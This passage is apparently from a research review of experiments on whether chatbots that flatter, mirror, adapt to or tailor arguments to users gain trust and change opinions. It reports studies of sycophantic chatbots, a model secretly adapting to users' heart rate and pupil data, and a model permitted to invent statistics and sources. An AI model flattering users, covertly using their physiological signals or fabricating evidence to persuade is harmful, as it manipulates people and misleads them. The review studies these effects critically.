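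The evidence also comes almost entirely from single sessions. Participants in the advice experiments read one reply or had one conversation. Batista and Griffiths' study took a typical participant 5.4 minutes, and Carro's took less than half an hour. Carro notes that trust may need more time and feedback to form.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, provides the main evidence from longer use. It reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations, including one that followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot gave people emotional support and boosted their self-esteem immediately. Over time, it also changed how they approached their closest relationships, and dealing with other people came to feel harder and less rewarding. This could make people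 return to the chatbot more often, but they might do so because it is comforting and undemanding, without becoming more confident that its advice is right.

Trust could rise or fall over weeks of use. People who ask about facts will sometimes discover that the chatbot agreed with a mistake, as Carro's participants did. People who ask about a conflict in a relationship may never find out, especially if they stop discussing it with the other person. But over many conversations they may notice that the chatbot takes their side in every argument.

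Short trials can mislead. Early users seemed to like OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. After its release, the update provoked a public backlash, as the preprint by Cheng and colleagues notes. However, the people who complained were not a representative sample, and the update's flattery was conspicuous. Sun and Wang's results suggest that users might have objected less to a chatbot that agreed with them as often but in a more neutral tone.

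## Whether a chatbot that resembles its user is more persuasive

To test whether resemblance makes a chatbot more persuasive, researchers need to compare two chatbots that make the same arguments, one in the user's style and one in a different style. Both must argue for a view the user doesn't already hold, since otherwise there is nothing to persuade them of. The closest experiments each miss part of this design. Some change how a chatbot sounds without matching it to the user, and others fit the message to the user but change its arguments too.

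### Debating a chatbot that writes like its user

In *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, McMahon (2026) had 20 people debate two versions of GPT-4o mini. One, called Star, imitated the participant's language, and the other, called Sun, avoided it. Each person held three debates with each version in random order, on statements such as "21 should be the legal driving age worldwide". For each statement, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, defended their view in at least 30 words, argued for up to five minutes with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and then rated their agreement again. At the end they answered a questionnaire about each chatbot on a scale from 1 to 5.

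| Measure | Star (similar) | Sun (dissimilar) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the chatbot's side, in points out of 100 | 5.67 | 7.20 | .970 |
| Trust | 3.08 | 2.79 | .218 |
| "I was persuaded by the system" | 2.84 | 2.53 | .465 |
| "The system communicated similar to me" | 2.95 | 2.42 | .250 |
| "I understood the system's arguments" | 4.00 | 3.16 | .028 |
| "The conversations were mentally demanding" | 2.11 | 2.74 | .032 |

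People trusted Star more and moved further towards Sun's side on average, but neither difference was significant. The difference in persuasion was smaller than the averages suggest. McMahon's test ranks participants by how differently the two chatbots moved them, and a p-value of .970 means that the ranks favouring each chatbot were almost perfectly balanced. Sun's higher average came from a few people who moved a long way. Five people ended up further from Sun's side than they had started, compared with one for Star. McMahon describes Sun as polarising, but establishing that would take a larger sample.

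The two chatbots also argued differently. McMahon instructed Star to reuse the participant's words and sentence structure, which left it less room to say anything new. One participant said that Star "just repeated the same structure and arguments". Sun could adopt the persona of an analyst who used only facts and evidence, or of a policy adviser. People persuaded by Sun may have been responding to its evidence or air of expertise rather than its unfamiliar style.

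Star and Sun did not differ much in style either, as researchers usually measure it. McMahon asked for a Language Style Matching score of 0.80 from Star and 0.25 from Sun, but the actual scores were 0.58 and 0.52. They differed more in vocabulary. The words Star shared with a user's message amounted to 62% of that message's length, compared with 32% for Sun. Despite this repetition, participants did not reliably report that Star communicated more like them, so the thesis gives little support to the premise that users notice mirroring.

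People who trusted Star more tended to move less towards its side (r = −.52, p = .019). McMahon suggests that they saw it as an honest but feeble opponent. No such pattern appeared for Sun (r = .12) or for the two chatbots together (r = −.12), and one correlation among 20 people is weak evidence. McMahon presents the thesis as a pilot, and most participants were fellow students and peers. McMahon found no evidence that a chatbot is more persuasive when its style is similar to the user's, but a study this small would probably miss anything short of a large effect.

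### Emotional language and donations

Two larger experiments measured both people's trust in a chatbot and what they did after talking to it. Neither matched the chatbot's manner to the user's, so they do not test mirroring, but they do test the next step in the argument, that people are more influenced by a chatbot they trust.

*Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 344 people in the EU and the UK chatted for three minutes with a version of GPT-4o that was raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot used either optimistic or pessimistic language. Afterwards, participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. They trusted the optimistic chatbot more (p = .005), thought it more competent and felt closer to it. Donations averaged €5.42 with the optimistic chatbot and €4.82 with the pessimistic one, but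 the difference was not statistically significant (p = .08).

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, repeated the comparison with 360 people and added two more contrasts, authoritative against submissive language and rational against emotional appeals, for a total of eight chatbot versions. People again trusted the pessimistic versions less, by 0.22 points (p = .02), and rated them 0.37 points lower for competence. This time, though, they tended to give the pessimistic versions more money (p = .05, a very small effect). Donations did not differ significantly across the eight versions (p = .07). Optimism raised trust in both experiments, but the differences in donations were uncertain and went in opposite directions.

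Empathy for the animals did not vary with the chatbot's language either. In the later experiment, it was about the same for all eight versions of the chatbot. In the earlier one, the chatbot's language affected neither empathy nor donations, but people who saw no picture before the chat reported more empathy and donated more than those who saw a picture of polar bears in distress.

Within the 2026 experiment, people who trusted the chatbot more did give more. Each extra point of trust went with another €0.97, and each extra point of competence with another €0.92. If those links were causal, the lower ratings of the pessimistic chatbots should have reduced the average donation by

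0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 ≈ €0.55.

A loss of that size would be hard to detect with about 180 people in each group, but donations did not differ even slightly in the predicted direction.

Trust and donations could be linked even if trust did not influence how much people gave. Participants chose their donation before rating the chatbot, so someone who had just given €8 had a reason to describe it as trustworthy. Generous people may also rate everyone more kindly.

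Another possibility is that lower trust did reduce donations, but the pessimistic chatbots also gave people better reasons to donate. They were instructed to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope, while the optimistic ones told success stories. People can distrust a pessimistic chatbot and still conclude that the animals need the money. Genç and colleagues suggest instead that the gloom put people in a worse mood, which made them more compliant. However, people who felt better gave more, which seems to conflict with that explanation. But as with trust, the effect may run the other way, with giving money improving people's mood.

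Both experiments used virtual money, so nobody had to give up anything of their own. Real donations might depend more on trust.

### Messages matched to personality

Advertising researchers have long tried to match messages to their readers' personalities. Language models made this much easier, because a short instruction can produce a version for each personality. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported an early test in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, for an iPhone advertisement aimed at someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". They did the same for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Participants saw both advertisements for a trait and marked on an 11-point scale which they found more effective, then completed a Big Five questionnaire.

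The table shows how strongly each trait predicted a preference for the advertisement aimed at people high in that trait. A value of 0.40 for extraversion means that someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average had a preference for the extraverted advertisement that was 0.40 standard deviations stronger than average.

| Trait | First sample (120 people) | Second sample (471 people) |
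|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

The effects were smaller in the larger sample but still clear for three of the four traits. They did not change significantly when Matz and colleagues told people that an AI had written the advertisements, or that it had aimed them at particular personalities. Matz and colleagues report seven sub-studies with 1,788 people, covering phones, shoes, exercise and climate policy. They conclude that personalised messages were more influential than non-personalised ones.

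Because everyone compared the same two advertisements, a general fondness for phones or advertising cannot explain these results. But people were judging which advertisement worked better, and they could prefer one without wanting the phone any more than before. The scale also had no neutral advertisement, so the results don't show whether extraverts favoured the extraverted version because it appealed to them or because the introverted one put them off.

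Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed each of 400 Americans one of four one-line advertisements for an imaginary phone. Human writers wrote two of them, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other two, one for people high in openness and one for people high in neuroticism. GPT-3.5 was already dated when the team first published the experiment in 2024. On five-point scales, people whose personality matched GPT-3.5's openness advertisement rated the product higher than other people did (4.14 against 3.71). They also said they were more likely to buy it (4.14 against 3.69) and to look for more information (4.33 against 3.73).

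The neuroticism advertisement did not have this effect. Matched readers scored it slightly lower than other readers did on all three questions, though not significantly. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people become wary of messages that touch on their anxieties. But Castiello and colleagues found that, in conversation, anxious people rated an anxious chatbot higher than other people did. The two results do not directly conflict, because an advertisement aimed at anxious people need not sound anxious.

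The openness result may have a simpler explanation, which is that open people are curious about new things and might rate any new phone highly, whatever the wording. Each person rated only one advertisement, and the researchers compared readers who differed in personality. To rule this explanation out, researchers need to show that open readers favour the openness advertisement by more than they favour others. In 2024, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* came closer to this with ten real political advertisements from Facebook, shown to samples of 440 and 804 people. People tended to find an advertisement more persuasive when it matched them more closely, even after the analysis allowed for how open each reader was and how much each advertisement appealed to open people in general. The study still measured only ratings, not whether anyone's political views changed.

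### Separating wording from argument

Matching a message to a trait usually changes what it argues as well as how it sounds. Matz and colleagues used a model to write appeals for climate action. The appeals for people who value loyalty were about protecting the communities and places that readers love, while those for people who value fairness were about poor communities that lack the means to protect themselves. Both call for the same policy but give different reasons for it. This is tailoring rather than mirroring, because a reader who prefers one appeal may be responding to its reason.

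To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to keep the argument the same. They might have a model argue one claim, such as that rising seas threaten coastal towns, in a lively voice and again in a reserved one. Judges who did not know the study's purpose would check that both versions contained the same facts, reasons and degree of confidence. The researchers would then randomly assign extraverts and introverts to read one version. If wording that resembles the reader is more persuasive, the lively version should change extraverts' views more than the reserved version does, and the reverse should hold for introverts. If the lively version changes both groups' views more, it is simply better written.

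The experiment would also need a generic version, because a mismatched message can be less persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals personalised to the reader's group with generic appeals and with "falsely personalized" ones. The falsely personalised appeals did worse than the generic ones throughout, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of two studies. Comparing only matched and mismatched messages would have made the harm from mismatching look like a benefit of matching.

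Another Leiden bachelor's thesis, by Oleksa (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, shows how to hold the substance constant, though it varied closeness and not similarity. One hundred and eight people judged four moral dilemmas, received a chatbot's advice, and could discuss it before revising their judgement. The advice was the same in substance for everyone. One chatbot expressed care for the user, one treated the dilemma as a problem the two of them shared, and one was neutral. Oleksa measured influence by the weight of advice,

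weight = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement).

Someone who starts at 20, receives advice of 60 and finishes at 30 has moved a quarter of the way, a weight of 0.25.

Neither of the two friendlier chatbots had significantly more influence than the neutral one. But participants barely noticed any difference between the three, so the experiment may not have varied closeness enough to test its effect. In an exploratory analysis, people who were unsure of their first judgement followed the caring chatbot more than the neutral one. If that result holds in a new sample, a chatbot's manner may matter most to people who have little other basis for deciding.

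Cheng and colleagues also kept the content fixed when they rewrote responses in a friendly tone, and the change in tone made no significant difference to how right people felt they were. The rewrites used the same voice for everyone, so a voice like the reader's own might have a different effect.

### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A chatbot could also adjust its manner to a person's reactions from moment to moment. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported the clearest gain in persuasion of any experiment in this section. In the experiment, 24 people talked to GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through a virtual reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes. In each, the chatbot argued against a different one of the person's opinions, on subjects such as AI ethics or the cost of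 living.

In two of the four conversations, the model received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupils had varied during each turn, along with their resting levels. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither the measurements nor these instructions. The first two conversations included one of each kind, and participants did not yet know about the sensing. Before the third, the experimenter told them that the chatbot would now read their signals, but it did so in only one of the last two conversations.

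When the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on a seven-point scale when it adapted to them and 2.33 when it did not, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Over all four conversations, their attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it adapted, also on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without, and away from it in six conversations of each kind.

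This is adaptation, but not necessarily mirroring. A model that judged a person to be agitated might reply calmly, which would make it less like them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that adapting a chatbot's manner to the person can persuade them, but not that its manner has to resemble theirs.

It is also uncertain whether the signals mattered, because the instructions changed along with the data. A model told to infer emotions and pick a tone might have become more persuasive even if the numbers had been meaningless. In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues had four researchers judge whether replies adapted to emotion. They saw adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the signals and the instruction to use them, 38 of 252 when it had only the instruction, and 7 of 252 when it had only the signals. The combination visibly changed the text, but the test did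 not measure persuasion or check whether the model had identified anyone's emotions correctly. A better control would give the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate and pupil data.

The chatbot also asked questions less often when sensing was on. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% when sensing was off, and the conversations were slightly shorter. People may have found it more persuasive because it made more statements and asked fewer questions. If so, a fixed instruction to make statements might have worked as well, without sensors or adaptation.

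The study had 24 participants, recruited through a university, so the size of the effect on attitudes is very uncertain, and its interval comes close to zero. Participants also argued about a different topic in each conversation, and some opinions may have been easier to shift than others.

In the later conversations, once people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot less persuasive overall, and the advantage of the adapting version shrank from 1.42 points to a non-significant 0.33. The effect of sensing on their attitudes showed no such decline, though the experiment was too small to rule out some change. The disclosure always came at the halfway point, so tiredness or familiarity could have lowered the ratings instead. But the ratings dropped abruptly at that point rather than falling steadily over the session, which makes gradual tiredness less likely.

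### How far ratings predict persuasion

Four of these experiments measured both what people thought of a chatbot and what they then believed or gave. The two measures differed often enough that a rise in one is a poor guide to the other. Only Wei and colleagues found a significant rise in both, and the two no longer matched after the disclosure. In the first donation experiment, trust rose and donations may have risen slightly. In the second, the less trusted chatbots tended to raise more. In McMahon's debates, neither difference was reliable, and the averages moved in opposite directions.

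Ratings of persuasiveness may not match changes in opinion, partly because people can admire an argument without accepting its conclusion. One participant in Wei and colleagues' study said the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but had not changed a very strong opinion. People may also misjudge how far their opinions have moved. McMahon's participants felt slightly more persuaded by Star, although on average they had moved further towards Sun. Ratings of an advertisement's effectiveness have the same weakness, since they partly reflect people's views of what makes a good advertisement.

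Trust may still influence persuasion. The donation experiments changed trust by only a fraction of a point, so any resulting change in behaviour would have been small, and they also changed the arguments. A stronger test would change trust substantially without changing the text. Cheng and colleagues came close to this when they told some people that a human had written the reply, which raised trust but didn't noticeably increase the reply's influence.

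The fourth premise therefore needs its own evidence. Finding that people trust a matching chatbot more does not show that they will change their minds in response to it. Conversely, if a warning makes people rate a chatbot as less persuasive, its designers might wrongly conclude that users are now protected when the chatbot still changes their opinions as much as before.

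## Whether arguments tailored to a person's profile persuade better

A chatbot that tailors its arguments uses what it knows about the user to persuade them of a position it already has, whereas a chatbot that mirrors its user becomes more like them. Most experiments that isolate the effect of tailoring have found that it adds little to how persuasive the same model is without personal data. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) traces much of the public concern about tailoring to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election. Language models could go further and write a different message for every voter at almost no cost.

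### One position, two users

Suppose a city council instructs a chatbot to argue that buses should be free. The chatbot might tell a 24-year-old shift worker who rents a flat that she would save two fares a day and could afford to look for work further away. It might tell a 58-year-old driver who owns a shop in the centre that emptier roads would speed up his deliveries and that free buses would bring in more customers. The chatbot gives each user different reasons for the same position, and it could write both replies in the same style.

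Tailoring and mirroring can overlap, because a chatbot may copy someone's manner to persuade them. Hackenburg and Margetts, for example, told their model to use people's details to choose its tone and style as well as its arguments. Such experiments measure the combined effect of everything the model does with a profile.

### The comparison that isolates tailoring

To find out what tailoring adds, researchers need to compare a model that has the user's profile with the same model without it, keeping the topic, length and other instructions the same. Suppose the model moves people's opinions by 9 points with the profile and 8 points without it, while a human writer moves them by 5. Tailoring then adds 1 point. A study that compared only the tailored model with the human would find a 4-point advantage, but the model would have a 3-point advantage even without the profile. A study that compared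 the tailored model with no message would find an effect of 9 points.

Some researchers add a version of the model that receives somebody else's profile. This tests whether the arguments need to fit the person, but researchers still need a version that receives no profile, as they do when studying wording matched to personality.

The effect of tailoring is harder to isolate in conversations than in single messages. People reveal a lot about themselves when they argue, so a model without a profile can still adapt to them. Comparing conversations with and without a profile therefore measures what the profile adds to what the user reveals, which may be less than the full effect of fitting arguments to a person.

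### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for tailoring in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people hold short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4 and argued for a side chosen at random. In half the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

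People who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without such data (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This figure combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. When GPT-4 did not have the data, the odds were 21.9% higher than with a human who also lacked it, but the difference was not significant (p = .30). When human opponents had the data, the odds were 15.7% lower than when they did not, which was also not a significant difference.

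Dividing one result by the other gives the effect of the data alone:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49.

The odds were thus about 49% higher when GPT-4 had the data than when it did not. The article originally reported this difference as significant (p = .04) and concluded that tailored GPT-4 strongly outperformed the untailored version. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected increase is 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (p = .07). They now say this comparison can't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, and suggest the groups, with 150 people debating each version of GPT-4, were too small.

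An 81.2% rise in odds is also a smaller change than it sounds. If half of the people who debate a human end up above a certain level of agreement, the odds are 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, or 64.4% of people, an increase of 14.4 percentage points. The article's other well-known figure, that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive, is the same result in another form.

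Some later papers misdescribe the comparison. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, write that models were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographic details, which attributes the whole difference to those details. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, first describe a comparison with a human who lacked the data, but later call the result an 81.2% increase in the "probability of persuasion with personalization", which confuses odds with probability and changes the comparison. The error did not come from the original preprint, since *AI’s new power of persuasion*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where part of the team worked, gives a slightly different figure of 81.7% but also uses debates between humans as the baseline.

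The mistake could affect the design of later experiments. Dalmiere and colleagues converted the 81.2% into an expected effect of 0.33 standard deviations and used that to decide how many people to recruit. By the same formula, the corrected figure for the data alone gives about 0.22. An experiment on tailoring would need more than twice as many people to detect the smaller effect.

If personal data did help GPT-4, the data probably changed the content of its arguments more than their style. Salvi and colleagues compared the arguments GPT-4 wrote with and without the data, and found little difference in features such as length, pronoun use, emotional tone and analytical language.

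### Two large tests of political persuasion

Hackenburg and Margetts tested single messages instead of debates. In July 2023, GPT-4 wrote arguments of about 200 words for people in the United States, 8,587 of whom completed the experiment. Some read a message written for their own profile, which gave the model one to nine details such as their age, religion, occupation and party. Others read a message written for a false profile or for nobody in particular, and a control group read nothing. The table shows how much each kind of message raised support for its position, in percentage points above the control group.

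| Issue | Own profile | No profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, tailored messages were slightly less persuasive than untailored ones, though the difference was not significant (p = .226). They were significantly less persuasive on China and NATO. Giving GPT-4 nine details about a person worked no better than giving it one.

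Readers of a message written for their own profile were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the untailored message to say it would best persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. They apparently noticed the tailoring to a small extent, but were not more persuaded by it.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest arguments for a policy may appeal to nearly everyone. If so, replacing one of them with a more personal argument will make a message less persuasive. GPT-4's messages may also have reflected mistaken or stereotyped assumptions about what people in a particular group believe. An argument written for a typical young Democrat may not suit the many who differ from that profile.

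*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested tailoring in conversation, on a much larger scale and with better information for the models. The study had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants first rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words.

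The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to include the person's rating and explanation in the model's prompt. They also trained some models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal information. In the third method, a separate reward model scored at least a dozen possible replies and chose the one it predicted would most persuade that person. The last two methods added nine details about the person, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

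On average, personalisation moved people 0.43 percentage points further towards the model's position (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). None of the three personalisation methods added more than 1 point. The average gain was roughly a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which the average conversation moved people. The table compares this gain with the effects of other changes in the same experiments.

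| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model choosing persuasive replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The last row compares two versions of a model that were probably the same size, so the difference seems to come from post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Not every kind of post-training had a large effect. In models that their developers had already trained extensively, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average, not much more than personal data did.

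The most persuasive models supplied the most information. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The gain from using a personal profile was about the same as that associated with one and a half extra claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

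Two of the other prompts also asked the model to adapt to the person. One told it to connect its position to the person's core moral values, and the other told it to draw out their views before arguing. Both were significantly less persuasive than a prompt that simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible. This may be because the model spent time on the person's values or views, which left less time for evidence.

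### Donation appeals

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* reports two experiments on donation appeals, with 658 and 642 Americans. Participants read six short social media posts for cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The researchers sorted them into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each person read posts written for their own group, posts written for a different group and generic posts. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest.

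In the first experiment, posts written for the reader's own group raised no more money than generic posts. In the second, the tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts (p = .010), a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

GPT-4.5's tailoring may not have contributed to this gain, because the researchers used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments but changed the human writers. In the first experiment, students and researchers trained in behavioural science wrote for groups they often did not belong to. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves. The benefit of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and GPT-4.5 posts, so the researchers could not attribute it to either. But in the second experiment, readers found GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7).

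The effect of a false profile also depended on the measure. In both experiments, people found GPT-4.5's posts less persuasive when it had written them for a different group, but donations fell only in the first experiment. In the second, posts aimed at the wrong group raised almost as much as generic ones (11.0% and 11.1% of the bonus).

### Personal data and invented statistics

Timm and colleagues tested whether arguments that use personal data persuade better when they also include invented statistics. They had 33 people debate GPT-4o mini four times, on subjects such as whether governments should limit space tourism. Participants defended their own opinions, and the model took the other side.

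A plain version of the model was instructed to change the person's mind. A personalised version also received the person's age, gender, profession, education, country and scores on the Big Five personality traits. A third version could make up statistics and sources. A fourth, mixed version used three copies of the model for each reply. One suggested how to approach the person, another supplied suitable statistics, and the last wrote the reply.

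| Version | Debates in which opinion moved towards the model |
|---|---|
| Plain | 42.7% |
| Personalised | 34.0% |
| Invented statistics | 43.5% |
| Mixed | 51.0% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Timm and colleagues emphasise that the mixed version changed opinions in 51% of cases, compared with 32% for a written argument by a person. But those two conditions differ in who wrote the argument, whether people could reply and what strategy the writer used. The mixed version also planned its replies in a way the others did not. To show that personal data made invented statistics more effective, the researchers would have needed to test a version that planned in the same way without the data.

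The personalised version may have done poorly because it used much of each reply to empathise with people and restate their opinions, which left less room for facts. McMahon's chatbot Star also had less to say about the topic when it reused participants' own words.

One of their debates also shows why some knowledge of a person could help. The version with invented statistics tried to persuade a supporter of climate disclosure rules by describing how much the rules would cost companies, a cost that supporters probably already accept. The model could have learned this from the debate itself, without any personal data.

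### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies disappears when each one is reduced to the same comparison.

| Study | Information in the profile | Outcome | Result with the profile, compared with no profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, as corrected | Six demographic and political details | Agreement after a debate | Odds 48.7% higher (p = .07) |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political details | Support after reading a message | 1.37 points lower (p = .226) |
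| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinion and reasons, in some cases with nine further details | Agreement after a conversation | 0.43 points higher (interval 0.22 to 0.64) |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | Share of a 10-cent bonus donated | No significant difference, then 2.6 points higher (p = .010) |
| Timm and colleagues | Five demographic details and personality | Share of debates that moved opinion | 8.7 points lower (very uncertain) |

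The GPT-4 debates look like an exception mainly because their best-known figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters. The corrected interval ranges from slightly lower odds to more than double the odds, so it is compatible with a gain as small as the one in the 2025 experiments.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) has the same baseline problem. It pooled 12 results from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between models and people (0.02 standard deviations, p = .530). Every result compared a model with a human, and the model had personal data in only one of them, which came from the GPT-4 debates, so the pooled result doesn't show whether tailoring helps. Hölbling and colleagues list tailoring as a neglected research topic.

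The experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues also doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. They gave 835 people texts on ten political issues, either neutral or tailored to the reader by language models. GPT-4's tailored texts changed attitudes no more than the neutral text did. Since GPT-4 wrote no untailored texts, its tailoring may have failed, or its arguments may have been too weak to persuade anyone, whether tailored or not.

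The type of personal data might matter too. Demographic details are a poor guide to what will convince someone, because people of the same age and party often hold the same view for different reasons. Someone's own explanation of their opinion should be far more useful, but models given such explanations in the 2025 experiments gained less than a point. Personality scores did not clearly help either, although the experiment that used them was too small to rule out a benefit. In the studies of advertisements described earlier, some people preferred wording that matched their personality, but those studies mostly measured ratings of the advertisements or products.

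Differences between topics probably explain some of the variation. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, the tailored message averaged higher on digital privacy, though not significantly, and lower on the other three issues. They also cite research by Tappin and colleagues in which targeting by demographic and political attributes had a significant advantage on only some issues. For tailoring to help, people must differ in which arguments persuade them; if one argument for NATO works best on almost everyone, a profile doesn't help a model choose a better one.

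How a study measures persuasion can also make tailoring look more or less effective, since ratings of a message are a poor guide to whether it changes minds. Asking people to spend money is a stricter test than asking for ratings, but it is still a weak test when they are spending only a few cents of someone else's money. The format of the GPT-4 debates may also have affected the results. Many participants probably had to defend a position they did not hold, and most versions of the opponent left them slightly more attached to their assigned side.

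Another possible explanation is how much the model could say. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. A model that can make only a few points has to choose them well, and a profile might help it choose. A model that makes 25 claims in a conversation will probably mention something that appeals to each user without knowing anything about them. The results for short written messages do not fit this explanation well, since tailoring gave GPT-4's 200-word arguments no advantage and did not clearly improve GPT-4.5's much shorter donation appeals. Researchers could test the explanation by limiting the length of a model's replies in some conversations but not others, and giving the model a profile of the user in half of each group.

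### Persuasion by information alone

Models can be very persuasive without relying mainly on tailoring. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and instructed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to persuade mainly by providing information. In conversations about UK policy, the models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

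The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they could supply more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write at human length and speed, the models made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. They became 4.2 points less persuasive, even though people rated them 7.5 points more human-like, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. That 4.2-point loss is about ten times the gain from personal data in the 2025 experiments.

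Fitting the conversation to the other person did not give the human persuaders an advantage either. In 71% of their conversations, they said they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so weaker persuaders may have preferred certain strategies.

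The models were also better than professional canvassers at raising money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations achieve, increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence.

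The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought the other party had lied (r = .05).

Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

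Participants had also agreed to these conversations as part of a paid survey, and the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere, so the models may have less influence on people who have not agreed to a long discussion.
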